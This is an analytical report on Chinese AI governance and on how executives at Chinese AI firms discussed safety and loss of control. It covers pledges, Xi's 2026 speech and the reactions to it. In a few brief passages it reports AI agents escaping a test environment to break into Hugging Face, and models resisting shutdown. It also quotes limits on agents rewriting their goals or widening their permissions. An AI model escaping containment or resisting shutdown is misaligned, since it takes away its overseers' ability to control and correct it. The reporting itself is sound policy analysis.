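On 26 July 2025, the day the conference opened, its organisers published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The full text is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of the 13 proposals are about development, such as digital infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries. The tenth is about safety, and several others contain safety measures:

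- **Safety governance (10).** Assess risks in time, manage AI by category and level of risk, build a system for testing it, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The drafters also want more research spending, systems that people can interpret, and ways to trace AI services so as to prevent misuse.
- **Open source (5).** Develop a compliance system and put technical safety guidelines for open-source communities into effect.
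- **Standards (8).** Speed up technical standards for security, industry and ethics, with an emphasis on industry's part in writing them.
- **Public services (9).** Assess the safety of AI in healthcare, education and transport regularly.
- **Help for developing countries (12).** Build platforms through which countries recognise one another's safety assessments.

Under mutual recognition, a developer that passed a test in one country would not have to repeat it in another, and regulators would need to agree on what the test measures. China's current filing test could not serve this purpose, because much of it checks whether answers follow Chinese political rules.

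The 2025 action plan proposes many remedies but names very few harms. It does not mention weapons, extinction or AI that escapes human control, although its principles include "safety and controllability". The conference's Shanghai Declaration, issued a year earlier, called for preventing misuse by hackers and terrorists, while the plan refers only to "misuse and abuse". The declaration therefore gave company leaders a slightly more specific official statement of risk to cite.

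The plan's wording also complicates the view that official phrases come down from Xi. Its opening paragraph calls AI an "international public good" that brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and Xi had used both expressions in his April speech to the Politburo. But the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) referred to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics" nine months before that speech. "Unprecedented" is a common enough word that Xi's staff may not have taken it from there. Still, his April wording would have seemed less new to anyone who had attended the 2024 conference than it does in a history of Politburo texts.

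### Who was supposed to carry it out

The plan doesn't assign these tasks to anyone or set deadlines of its own. It addresses "all parties" and uses "we need to" throughout. Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued under the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that nobody had publicly identified the government bodies that would implement it. The plenum decision also named no agency for AI safety, but it required departments to divide up the work and gave them until 2029.

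The plan still had some official weight. The foreign ministry published it, and the Premier used the same opening ceremony to propose a global AI cooperation organisation, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. The AI Frontiers article on CnAISDA describes the plan as a competing vision to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which the White House released that month. On this reading, the plan was mainly aimed at foreign governments, especially those that feared American control of the technology, and Chinese founders were at most a secondary audience.

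Events over the next year suggest that officials took up the development proposals more readily. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) writes that global governance had moved from principles towards institutions and projects since the plan. Yao and his team list Chinese initiatives including cooperation on applying AI across industries and on open-source models. They also find that security issues had "relatively weakened in emphasis" in many countries' policies. In July 2026 the state planning agency, the NDRC, and other departments issued a cooperation plan under their own names. The Shanghai Municipal Government begins its account of that plan, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), with data, computing power and open-source development.

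Some of the safety measures may have gone ahead without the Action Plan. TC260 began work on a standard for grading AI risks in the autumn of 2025, and China already had rules on labelling AI-generated content, which help people trace it. Both fit the plan's tenth proposal, but they continued work that the committee or regulators had already planned, so it would be wrong to credit the plan with them.

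The thirteenth proposal addresses companies most directly. It encourages AI enterprises from different countries to talk and cooperate on ethics and safety "in specific domains and scenarios". This gave Chinese firms some justification for joining foreign discussions of AI safety, but no reason to start one in China.

### What changed in the companies' pledge

On the afternoon of 26 July, CAICT and its partners released a revised version of the December 2024 safety pledge at the safety plenary. The first five promises remained the same. In the sixth, CAICT's bilingual text replaces the earlier phrase about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots with wording about abuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景).

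Concordia AI sees slightly more emphasis on frontier safety in the new wording of the companies' joint pledge. That reading fits the general wording, but the kind of harm described has also changed. The old phrase leaned towards loss of control, while the new one refers to misuse by people. Three months after Xi called the risks of AI unprecedented, the pledge had moved away from the idea that an AI system itself might be the problem. Yu Xiaohui named weapons of mass destruction at the same session, but the pledge does not mention them.

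The new seventh promise, on international cooperation, also covers teaching the public about AI and helping to close the "intelligence divide". Almost all of this matches the themes of the Action Plan, published the same day. The drafters of the two documents were probably following the same diplomatic line, since neither group could have copied from the other at the last minute. If official priorities shaped the revision, their influence is clearest in this promise.

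A small difference between the Chinese and English versions supports this. In the Chinese preamble, the companies' self-discipline is a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while in the English one it is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". The drafters evidently thought about what foreign readers would want to hear.

Five companies had joined the original 17 by the time of the conference: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is known mainly for building the most advanced language models. Moonshot AI, Baichuan and StepFun, which build large models, were still not on the list.

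### DeepSeek's reported absence

The official figures don't support the AI Frontiers article's report that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. Its absence would be significant because it would mean the company withdrew from a safety pledge just as it became a national champion. Concordia AI found the five new names on the pledge's website alongside the original 17, which included DeepSeek. In January 2026 CAICT gave the total as 22, so DeepSeek could have left only if another company had taken its place.

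The misunderstanding probably comes from the way CAICT launched the revised text. Its announcement lists no company signatories. The members of CnAISDA launched the framework, and CAICT presented it with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another ministry think tank. CAICT said it would put the framework into practice with companies that had signed the pledge. DeepSeek was missing from the second round in the same sense as Alibaba or Tencent, so its absence is not evidence of what Liang Wenfeng thinks of AI risk.

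The companies' disclosures are better evidence of how seriously they took the pledge. CAICT reports that in July 2025, 18 firms described their measures in 43 short examples covering safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency procedures. Concordia AI found the examples fairly generic. Nobody outside the companies had to check them, and CAICT later suggested sandbox trials and work with third parties to verify such disclosures.

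CAICT's January 2026 report advises companies to set red lines and cites Alibaba, whose main points are personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI's framework for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. CAICT used this American example even though it had spent a year collecting good practice from Chinese signatories, and the report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their support.

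A more demanding Chinese framework was available by then. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it at the 2025 conference for developers of general-purpose models. It sets red lines and earlier warning indicators for dangers such as biological weapons, self-replication and deception, and the two organizations tested 18 models against it. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had argued at the 2024 conference that safety should improve in step with capability, which he called the "45-degree law". Huo Fupeng, an official from the NDRC, praised this idea at the 2025 safety plenary. In this case an official repeated a scientist's phrase, whereas the permission explanation assumes that officials speak first.

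### A company founder among the scientists

The plainest warning signed by a serving company leader was the Shanghai Consensus, a declaration issued outside the conference by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed it in July 2025. The signatories asked developers to provide assurance that their most advanced systems are safe, countries to commit to red lines that others can verify, and funders to support research on AI that is safe by design.

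Earlier statements from these meetings had mostly described the danger as a future one. This time the signatories added that some existing systems show the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao signed too.

Zhu's signature belongs at the level of loss of control, but it is harder to tell from a signature than from a speech which of a statement's claims a person would defend alone. Two people from Chinese developers, Zhipu's Zhang Peng and ByteDance's Li Hang, had signed the red lines in March 2024. Concordia AI's partial list of signatories for 2025 includes only one founder of a Chinese developer, so company participation did not visibly grow between the two meetings.

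StepFun had not signed the domestic pledge when its co-founder signed the Consensus. The 22 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge accepted a milder text with official sponsors, and its closest reference to loss of control was the phrase "uncontrollable elements". CAICT had no objection in principle to the stronger Consensus, which its January 2026 report describes without criticism as a call by scientists to set red lines for AI's behaviour.

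## What leaders of Chinese AGI developers said about risk

StepFun, whose co-founder signed the Shanghai Consensus, is one of several Chinese companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The leaders of these companies have reason to think about loss of control, since they are trying to build the systems that people might lose control of. If the Third Plenum of July 2024 made the subject safe to discuss, one would expect them to have begun discussing it afterwards, but most of their known statements on it came before the plenum.

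AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, and superintelligence means AI that can do such tasks much better. The Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) can mean something less ambitious. AI Safety in China points out that a draft AI law published by Chinese legal scholars in March 2024 defined it as a system with broad cognitive abilities that works in many fields, without comparing it to people. A founder who promises AGI in Chinese may therefore be promising only a versatile product.

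Zhipu's definition of AGI is closer to the Western one. TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025) reports that the company follows OpenAI's five levels of AGI, which run from basic dialogue to collective intelligence. Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, described them as a clear framework.

The table gives the main statements with a known or approximate date, leaving out the WAIC stage.

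| Leader | Statement | Date and audience | Nearest earlier official signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | AI should be explainable, safe and reliable | Second half of 2023, a talk in Chinese | The Interim Measures, July 2023 |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Signed the five red lines | March 2024, a scientists' meeting in Beijing, English and Chinese texts | Foreign Minister Wang Yi's call for human control, the same month |
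| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Wanted a minimum share of resources for safety | Between October 2023 and May 2024, in the Chinese debate | Unclear, because the date is approximate |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Put "superalignment" on the research agenda | May 2024, an international conference, in English | A Chinese-French statement on AI, the same month |
| Wang Xiaochuan, Baichuan | Compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause extinction | June 2024, a Beijing conference | Chinese-American talks on AI, May 2024 |
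| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Discussed AI safety | June 2024, the same conference | The same talks |
| Zhu Yibo, StepFun | Signed a warning that AI may escape control | July 2025, a scientists' meeting in Shanghai | Xi's remark on "unprecedented" risks, April 2025 |

The last column is less informative than it looks, because official statements were so frequent in the spring of 2024 that almost anything a founder said would have followed one within weeks, whether or not the founder had noticed it. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes several of these statements. In March, Wang Yi said that AI governance should ensure human control, among other things, and China co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. On 6 May, China and France issued a joint statement in which they spoke well of the Bletchley Declaration, and on 14 May, Chinese and American officials held their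 first talks on AI in Geneva.

These signals were also nearly all diplomatic. The government's work report that March promoted the use of AI across the economy and did not mention AGI. At home, the closest thing to political cover for founders came from Gao Wen, a scientist who had once lectured the Politburo on AI. In November and December 2023, he wrote in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Founders could see that Party editors would print such a warning from a scientist, but could not be sure they would have printed it from a businessman.

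### How Zhipu's vocabulary changed before the plenum

Zhipu is the most useful case because its leaders spoke early and their statements cover the whole period. It also had reason to be careful, because it could lose contracts as well as a regulator's goodwill over an unwelcome remark. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes it as focused on state customers, and Singer ranks it third among Chinese providers of language models to businesses.

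Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is also a professor at Tsinghua University, and his lecture slides make it possible to follow the change in wording. In the second half of 2023, Tang (2023), in *大模型时代的认知智能*, set out a ten-year plan in Chinese:

- **One year:** match OpenAI, and look for uses in national security and ideology.
- **Three years:** generate content that is trustworthy, reliable, safe and explainable.
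- **Five years:** teach machines to reflect and make decisions.
- **Ten years:** reach AGI, with machines that have a rudimentary consciousness.

*Anquan* refers here to national security and to a quality of a chatbot's answers, not to the danger of a machine that people cannot stop. The wording is close to compliance language, and the Interim Measures were new at the time. Even the Chinese word for alignment (对齐) has an everyday meaning in the plan, where to "align with OpenAI" in the first year meant to catch up with it. Elsewhere Tang used the word in its technical sense of training a model to do what its user intends.

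By May 2024 Tang was using AI safety terms. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that he was pursuing "superalignment", so that AI would share human values and could reflect on itself, although Zhipu had not published any research on it. In *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, an English talk for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Tang (2024) listed superalignment and "AI Security" among the company's next research subjects, along with an operating system built around a language model and a model designed from the start to handle images as well as text.

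Tang covered safety in part of one slide out of 66 and did not name any harm. He gave more space to whether new abilities appear suddenly as models improve, a question that safety researchers also care about. He and his colleagues had found that models of three sizes did no better than chance on several tests until their training loss, a measure of prediction error, fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose. Tang presented this as a finding about performance, but if a dangerous ability behaved the same way, tests on a slightly weaker model would give little warning of it.

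The change in vocabulary probably came from OpenAI. In the same talk, Tang paired Zhipu's products with OpenAI's: ChatGLM with ChatGPT, CogView with the image generator DALL·E, and CodeGeeX with the programming model Codex. Zhipu's plan for a superalignment programme probably followed the same pattern. This fits the common-cause explanation, though Zhipu may have copied OpenAI's research agenda without sharing its fears.

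Chinese officials may have helped in a practical way in December 2023, when the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, called for projects on aligning large models with human values. The funding was small, about 3 million yuan shared with other subjects, but a Tsinghua professor would probably have heard of it. The call made alignment a respectable technical subject, though it did not invite anyone to warn the public.

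### Zhang Peng's signature

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, attended the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and signed the statement on red lines. The signatories wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. This is the earliest and strongest known statement on such risks by a Zhipu leader.

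AI Safety in China found it notable that Zhang and ByteDance's Li Hang signed, because neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. Zhang's sudden support for a warning is what the permission explanation predicts, but the setting offers a simpler reason. Most of the 24 signatories were scientists or governance experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' announcement, names the Beijing Academy of AI as a partner in the event, and the academy's leaders also signed.

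The academy may have reassured Zhang more than any official text did. Premier Li Qiang visited AI laboratories around the time of that month's legislative session, and the academy's presentation for him included a brief reference to AI safety. The visit suggests that the academy was in good standing with the leadership, though it is no evidence that the Premier approved of the red lines. A chief executive takes a fairly small political risk by signing alongside the heads of such a laboratory. Reassurance of this sort would be a kind of permission, given through personal contacts rather than a Party decision.

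IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) went further than Chinese law by calling for governments to register training runs above a certain size and for more than a third of AI research funding to go to safety. China's rules on generative AI applied only once a company offered a service to the public, so Zhang was endorsing state supervision at an earlier stage. Signing required nothing of Zhipu at the time, because the statement is addressed mainly to governments and does not bind the signatories' employers.

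The document's English title refers to red lines, while its Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". A Chinese reader who saw only the title might have taken the document for routine diplomacy.

Ten weeks later Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments as a company. Zhang told a Beijing audience about them in June. By the time the Central Committee met in July, Zhipu's leaders had warned of catastrophe in writing, promised to set thresholds, and added controlling superintelligence to their research agenda.

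### Little new after July 2024

Tang returned to the subject in a Chinese talk later that year (Tang 2024, *GLM*). He lists a video model from July 2024, so he gave the talk in that month or later, most likely after the plenum. The research agenda is almost the same as in May, but the Chinese wording is somewhat more explicit. Tang says in it that the purpose of superalignment is to solve the safety problem of superintelligence (解决超级智能的安全问题). The difference may come from the layout, since the English slide consists of short labels, but it could also be cited in support of the permission explanation.

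In the same talk, Tang described Zhipu's GLM-4 as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics, coding and *anquan*, among other things. Tang used *anquan* there to mean a score on a test, and forty slides later to mean keeping control of something more intelligent than any person.

Tang expected superintelligence to arrive through self-learning, with AI improving until it surpassed people in every respect. In 2023 he estimated that this would take 5 to 20 years, putting it between 2028 and 2043. His expectation seems to conflict with the first red line Zhang had signed, which concerns AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously. The two are compatible if people supervise and approve each round of improvement. The slides include no method for doing this, which is the part of the problem that superalignment is supposed to solve.

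There is less on record from Zhang himself after the plenum. The list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, kept by the American non-profit FAR.AI, includes him only for the Beijing statement. The same scientists issued another statement in Venice in September 2024, less than two months after the plenum, and his name is not on it. If the plenum had made him more confident, signing in Venice would have been an easy way to show it. This is weak evidence against the permission explanation, since he may simply not have attended.

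In September 2025 a reporter asked Zhang about superintelligence, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had just predicted could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang thought the concept too vague for a timetable and expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). His answer was a forecast about capability. That same month, TC260 made loss of control a governing principle in its second safety framework.

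Business motives may explain the tone better than politics does. Zhang was presenting a new model, GLM-4.6, that day, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. In April, Zhipu had also started the process of listing its shares. A company about to sell shares has reason to avoid promising a superintelligence it may not deliver, and little reason to tell investors that one might be uncontrollable.

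The main change in Zhipu's language thus took place between the second half of 2023 and May 2024. The Bletchley summit and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative fall in that interval, though the plenum does not, so it is hard to separate foreign from official influence. Tang continued to address safety later. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes a 2026 plan with four aims, one of which is safety constraints that grow with a model's abilities.

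### Kai-Fu Lee, Wang Xiaochuan and Yang Zhilin

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI wanted companies to devote a minimum share of their staff or funding to safety, rather than calling for red lines. *The State of AI Safety in China* groups him with Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, who made similar proposals. Their suggested minimums ranged from 10% to 20%. The idea had been essentially absent from Chinese debate before October 2023.

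In March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, who once ran the software company Kingsoft, said that makers of equipment for nuclear power plants spend 95% of their research and development budgets on safety, so 10% or 15% is a modest request for a technology that could cause human extinction. A common minimum would also help a careful company, because its competitors would have to meet it too. But each company decides what counts as safety. Ant Group, with its unverified 20% of staff working on "ethics", could have met Lee's minimum without studying loss of control at all.

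Lee proposed a remedy without tying it to a particular harm, so the proposal fits none of the four levels of corporate speech. It goes beyond compliance wording because no Chinese rule required such a minimum. Lee still treated safety as a matter of resources and design in February 2026, when a dialogue at Fudan University included calls for safety engineering and independent safety mechanisms.

Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan used the most alarming language in the table. His comparison of AGI to nuclear bombs in June 2024 meets several conditions for good evidence of permission, because he was a serving chief executive, spoke in China, and named a harm that no regulation required him to mention. Baichuan had helped draft TC260's filing requirements, so its staff knew that an official document could mention deception and self-replication, but the requirements do not mention human extinction.

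Wang spoke a month before the plenum and a month after the Seoul summit, and Zhang Peng talked about Seoul at the same conference, so foreign influence is at least as plausible an explanation as a domestic signal. The Beijing Academy of AI ran the conference and had helped to host the red-lines meeting in March, giving three of these leaders, Zhang, Wang and Yang Zhilin, a place to talk about safety within four months. This is better evidence of why they spoke then than any single text from China's leadership.

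Yang's company, Moonshot AI, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the domestic pledge, so a count of pledges would miss him.

### StepFun, MiniMax and Alibaba

MiniMax, by contrast, signed both pledges, though only after the plenum. Signing was a company decision, and neither the signatures nor the WAIC speech by its founder, Yan Junjie, shows how far he shares the concerns behind the pledges.

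The evidence for StepFun is Zhu Yibo's signature in July 2025. It is the only item in the table that both came after the plenum and clearly concerns loss of control, so it is the best candidate for an effect of official signals. But Zhang Peng had signed a similar text 16 months earlier, so Xi's April remarks could not have encouraged him.

Alibaba, by contrast, is a large platform whose researchers build some of China's most widely used models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of superintelligence in 2025, after the plenum had put AI safety into a Party decision and Alibaba had signed the domestic pledge. The head of a large platform was evidently free to name the field's most ambitious goal, but Alibaba's leaders still rarely discussed its dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

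Wu has a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence that a start-up founder lacks. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and customers who expect AI to become far more powerful will want to rent more of it. A warning about control would not help sales, so he could take the risk very seriously and still leave it out of his speeches.

Zhang Peng's history is a good reason not to assume that leaders who are quiet about risk are unconcerned. He may have worried about existential risk for years before he signed the red lines, or he may have started that week. In February 2024, an observer would have had no evidence that he did not care.

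### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks. Zhipu issued its Hong Kong prospectus on 30 December 2025, and MiniMax prepared one at about the same time. Disclosure rules and the fear of being sued for omissions shape the risk section of a prospectus far more than political permission does. Lawyers draft this section and have an incentive to include any danger that could reduce the value of the shares.

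The main risks for Zhipu's investors include competition, rapid technical change that could make its models obsolete, dependence on other companies' computing power, and new Chinese rules that could raise its costs. Zhang Peng had signed a statement in March 2024 asking governments to regulate the training of large models. Treating regulation as a risk to investors does not necessarily contradict that statement, because a rule can protect the public and still cost shareholders money.

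MiniMax's disclosure is more specific than anything in the safety pledges, because it names a product, a type of abuse and those who say they were harmed. Film studios including Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued the company in California over its video generator, Hailuo AI. They alleged that MiniMax had copied well-known characters and that it knew or should have known that users could do the same. The second allegation concerns misuse by users, though the harm is to copyright. The companies' domestic pledge contains no such example, because its drafters were not required to give one.

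Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research on general-purpose models and about 10% each on its model platform, on partnerships and investments, and on working capital. It listed no separate allocation for safety. Some of the research money may well go to safety, but outsiders cannot tell whether the share is close to the third that Zhang had endorsed in Beijing.

The listing brought further reporting duties. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), Zhipu's first such report under its registered name, includes science and technology ethics and information security among its topics. Chinese regulation already covered both, and the government had set up national ethics reviews for AI in 2023. The report also contains an index to the Hong Kong exchange's reporting code, so the choice of topics partly reflects what the exchange expects.

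Prospectuses are poor evidence of whether leaders had permission to discuss risk, even when they mention severe risks. A warning about dangerous AI may be there only because a lawyer wanted to be thorough. Anyone who counts risk language over time should count these filings separately from speeches and interviews, because two share offerings around the end of 2025 could otherwise look like a sudden increase in frankness.

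## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on loss of control and how executives responded

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. None of the earlier signals was a public speech by China's top leader expressing this fear, though a plenum decision outranks a speech and Xi was partly addressing foreign governments. If executives had been waiting for permission to discuss the danger, they should have spoken most frankly in the months that followed. Companies took some visible precautions, mostly against hacking, but leaders at Zhipu and Tencent talked about self-improving AI as something to build.

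### A single mention near the end

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four proposals, on open innovation, risk, respect for different civilisations and global governance. Under risk, he wanted AI to be a tool that people can trust. He repeated the measures he had listed in April 2025 (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response) and added that AI must always stay under human control. In the same paragraph he objected to countries that stretch national security to cover AI or put their own security above that of others. This was probably a complaint about American technology controls, so an executive who quoted the whole paragraph would also have been taking a side in a trade dispute.

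The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, occurs once in the speech, shortly before the end. In the official English version, Xi asks people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which ties the need for safeguards less closely to the speed of progress than the Chinese does. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, encouraged open-source development, and did not call for anyone to slow down.

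Xi also named no specific catastrophe. The speech does not mention weapons, deception or extinction, so an executive still had to supply the example, as after the April 2025 study session. The official translators also left the meaning of *anquan* unclear, rendering it as "secure" in the heading on risk, "safe" in a later passage, and "safety and security" once.

At the January 2026 study session, Xi had raised loss of control only as a risk of new technologies in general, and outsiders saw only a summary of his remarks. The full text of his July speech was public.

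Party members at home received the message too. On 21 July a website run under the Party's Propaganda Department reprinted China News Service's *人工智能向何处去？习近平强调八个字* (2026), which repeats the line about loss of control, as study material. Companies welcomed the speech, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). However, the newspaper introduced their praise with Xi's remarks on international cooperation, and companies risk little by praising a speech by Xi.

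### What specialists think the phrase means

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that misbehave. She doubts the leadership is worried about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. On that reading, people could lose control by letting obedient chatbots do too much of their thinking.

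Her best evidence for a technical concern is Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because "inherent" could refer to flaws in a model's design. But Chinese writers don't use these terms consistently. A week later, a commentary on the theory journal's website applied "secondary" (衍生) to risks that arise when people use AI agents. In November the computer scientist Fang Binxing applied it to the risk that an agent does something nobody wanted or authorised, even though the technology has no defect. Secondary risk in Fang's sense is very close to loss of control.

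Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focused more on where safety appeared in Xi's remarks. She writes that leaders used to leave it until the end or mention it briefly in a list, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place in this speech and had discussed it at more length at a national science conference a few days before. She connects the change to better Chinese models, which fits the common-cause explanation. In her account, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged far behind, but now that China wants to lead internationally, it has to show that it shares other countries' concerns.

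Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects practical consequences, including more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If executives agreed with her, they would have wanted to look responsible before the rules arrived, which gave them a reason to talk about safety whether or not they felt free to do so.

### An American accident in the same week

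The speech's effect is hard to separate from that of other events that month. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while looking for material related to the test. Moonshot AI also announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the conference. Anyone who began to worry about control in July could have been reacting to the speech, OpenAI's accident or the abilities of the new models.

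*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's main theory journal, soon linked the signal to the accident on its website. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary published on 24 July, compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. It explains why a system without malice can still be dangerous, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paper clips because it has no other goal. It cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and also the scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. The commentary sides mainly with those who are worried and calls the risk real.

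It then blames American policymakers for paying too little attention to safety, and calls on the world's leading AI companies to install guardrails. A Chinese executive could now discuss loss of control with official support and an example that embarrassed a competitor, which would take less courage than admitting that a Chinese model had done something similar.

The tone had been different in June, when *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays on AI. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, described the panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to bad strategy, and insisted that AI is a tool of production without a will of its own. Still, the subject was open to discussion before July. In January, the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue about superintelligence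 with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

### The foreign ministry's rebuff

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

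Reports differ on what he was rejecting. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei had also asked the United States to curb China's AI capabilities as part of the slowdown. Xinhua's English report leaves that out, which makes the ministry seem to be dismissing a general appeal for caution. A Chinese founder who read only Xinhua's version would reasonably have become more careful about sounding like Amodei.

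The quarrel had other causes. American agencies had just accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports the ministry's reply that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation. People at the accused firms would have found it awkward to endorse an American competitor's safety appeal that week, even if they agreed with it.

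Officials did not ban the subject, though. On 10 September the state news site Guangming Online had carried a Global Times story about three Anthropic researchers who warned that AI out of control could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translates the story in *2026*. On the day of Guo's remarks, TC260 published its third safety framework, which includes cases of models that resisted shutdown. The ministry was objecting to an American remedy for much the same problem that the Chinese standards committee described.

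Foreign reporters offered several explanations for this combination. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Such confidence would explain why an official could prepare for loss of control and still find talk of extinction exaggerated, though it may be misplaced if a model has already copied itself abroad. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart.

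The two governments resumed talks within two weeks. On 26 September they agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, with the next session planned for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion

In mid-November *Qiushi* published the period's bluntest official language on loss of control, in an article on AI governance by Qing Yuan. A digest on Qiushi's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), warns that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), which usually means recursive self-improvement at an ever faster pace, AI could develop goals that people did not expect, and the result could threaten human survival.

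Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post also gives reasons for caution. Some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article contains no call to slow down.

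In the digest, the extinction warning comes at the end of a paragraph on cross-border dangers, after deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. All of these support the claim that no country can manage AI alone. In the next paragraph, the author complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The warning is therefore one argument for the international governance that China was already promoting. The author may believe it sincerely, but an executive could see that the journal was also using the fear for diplomatic purposes.

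Scientists at home were discussing the mechanics in more detail. At a conference on large models on 20 November, Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, set out four limits, which Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) records:

- AI may plan for itself, but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but not build a self-sustaining cycle of expansion.
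- It may use tools, but not widen its own permissions.

Fang argues that an agent doesn't have to be conscious to resist human control. If it gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and look for ways around it. He blames reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results and can make the model give less weight to how it achieves them.

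### What company figures said and did

The table lists the main company statements and acts after the speech, leaving out DeepSeek's.

| Who | When | What they said or did | Harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | August | Reportedly created a department for AI data and safety | None |
| Zhipu | August | Held back a model's weights for two weeks | Hacking (misuse) |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | September | Suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks | None |
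| Zhang Hongjiang, investor | September | Wanted more work on safety, and human survival placed above national interest | Loss of control |
| Moonshot AI | By late October | Curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks | Hacking (misuse) |
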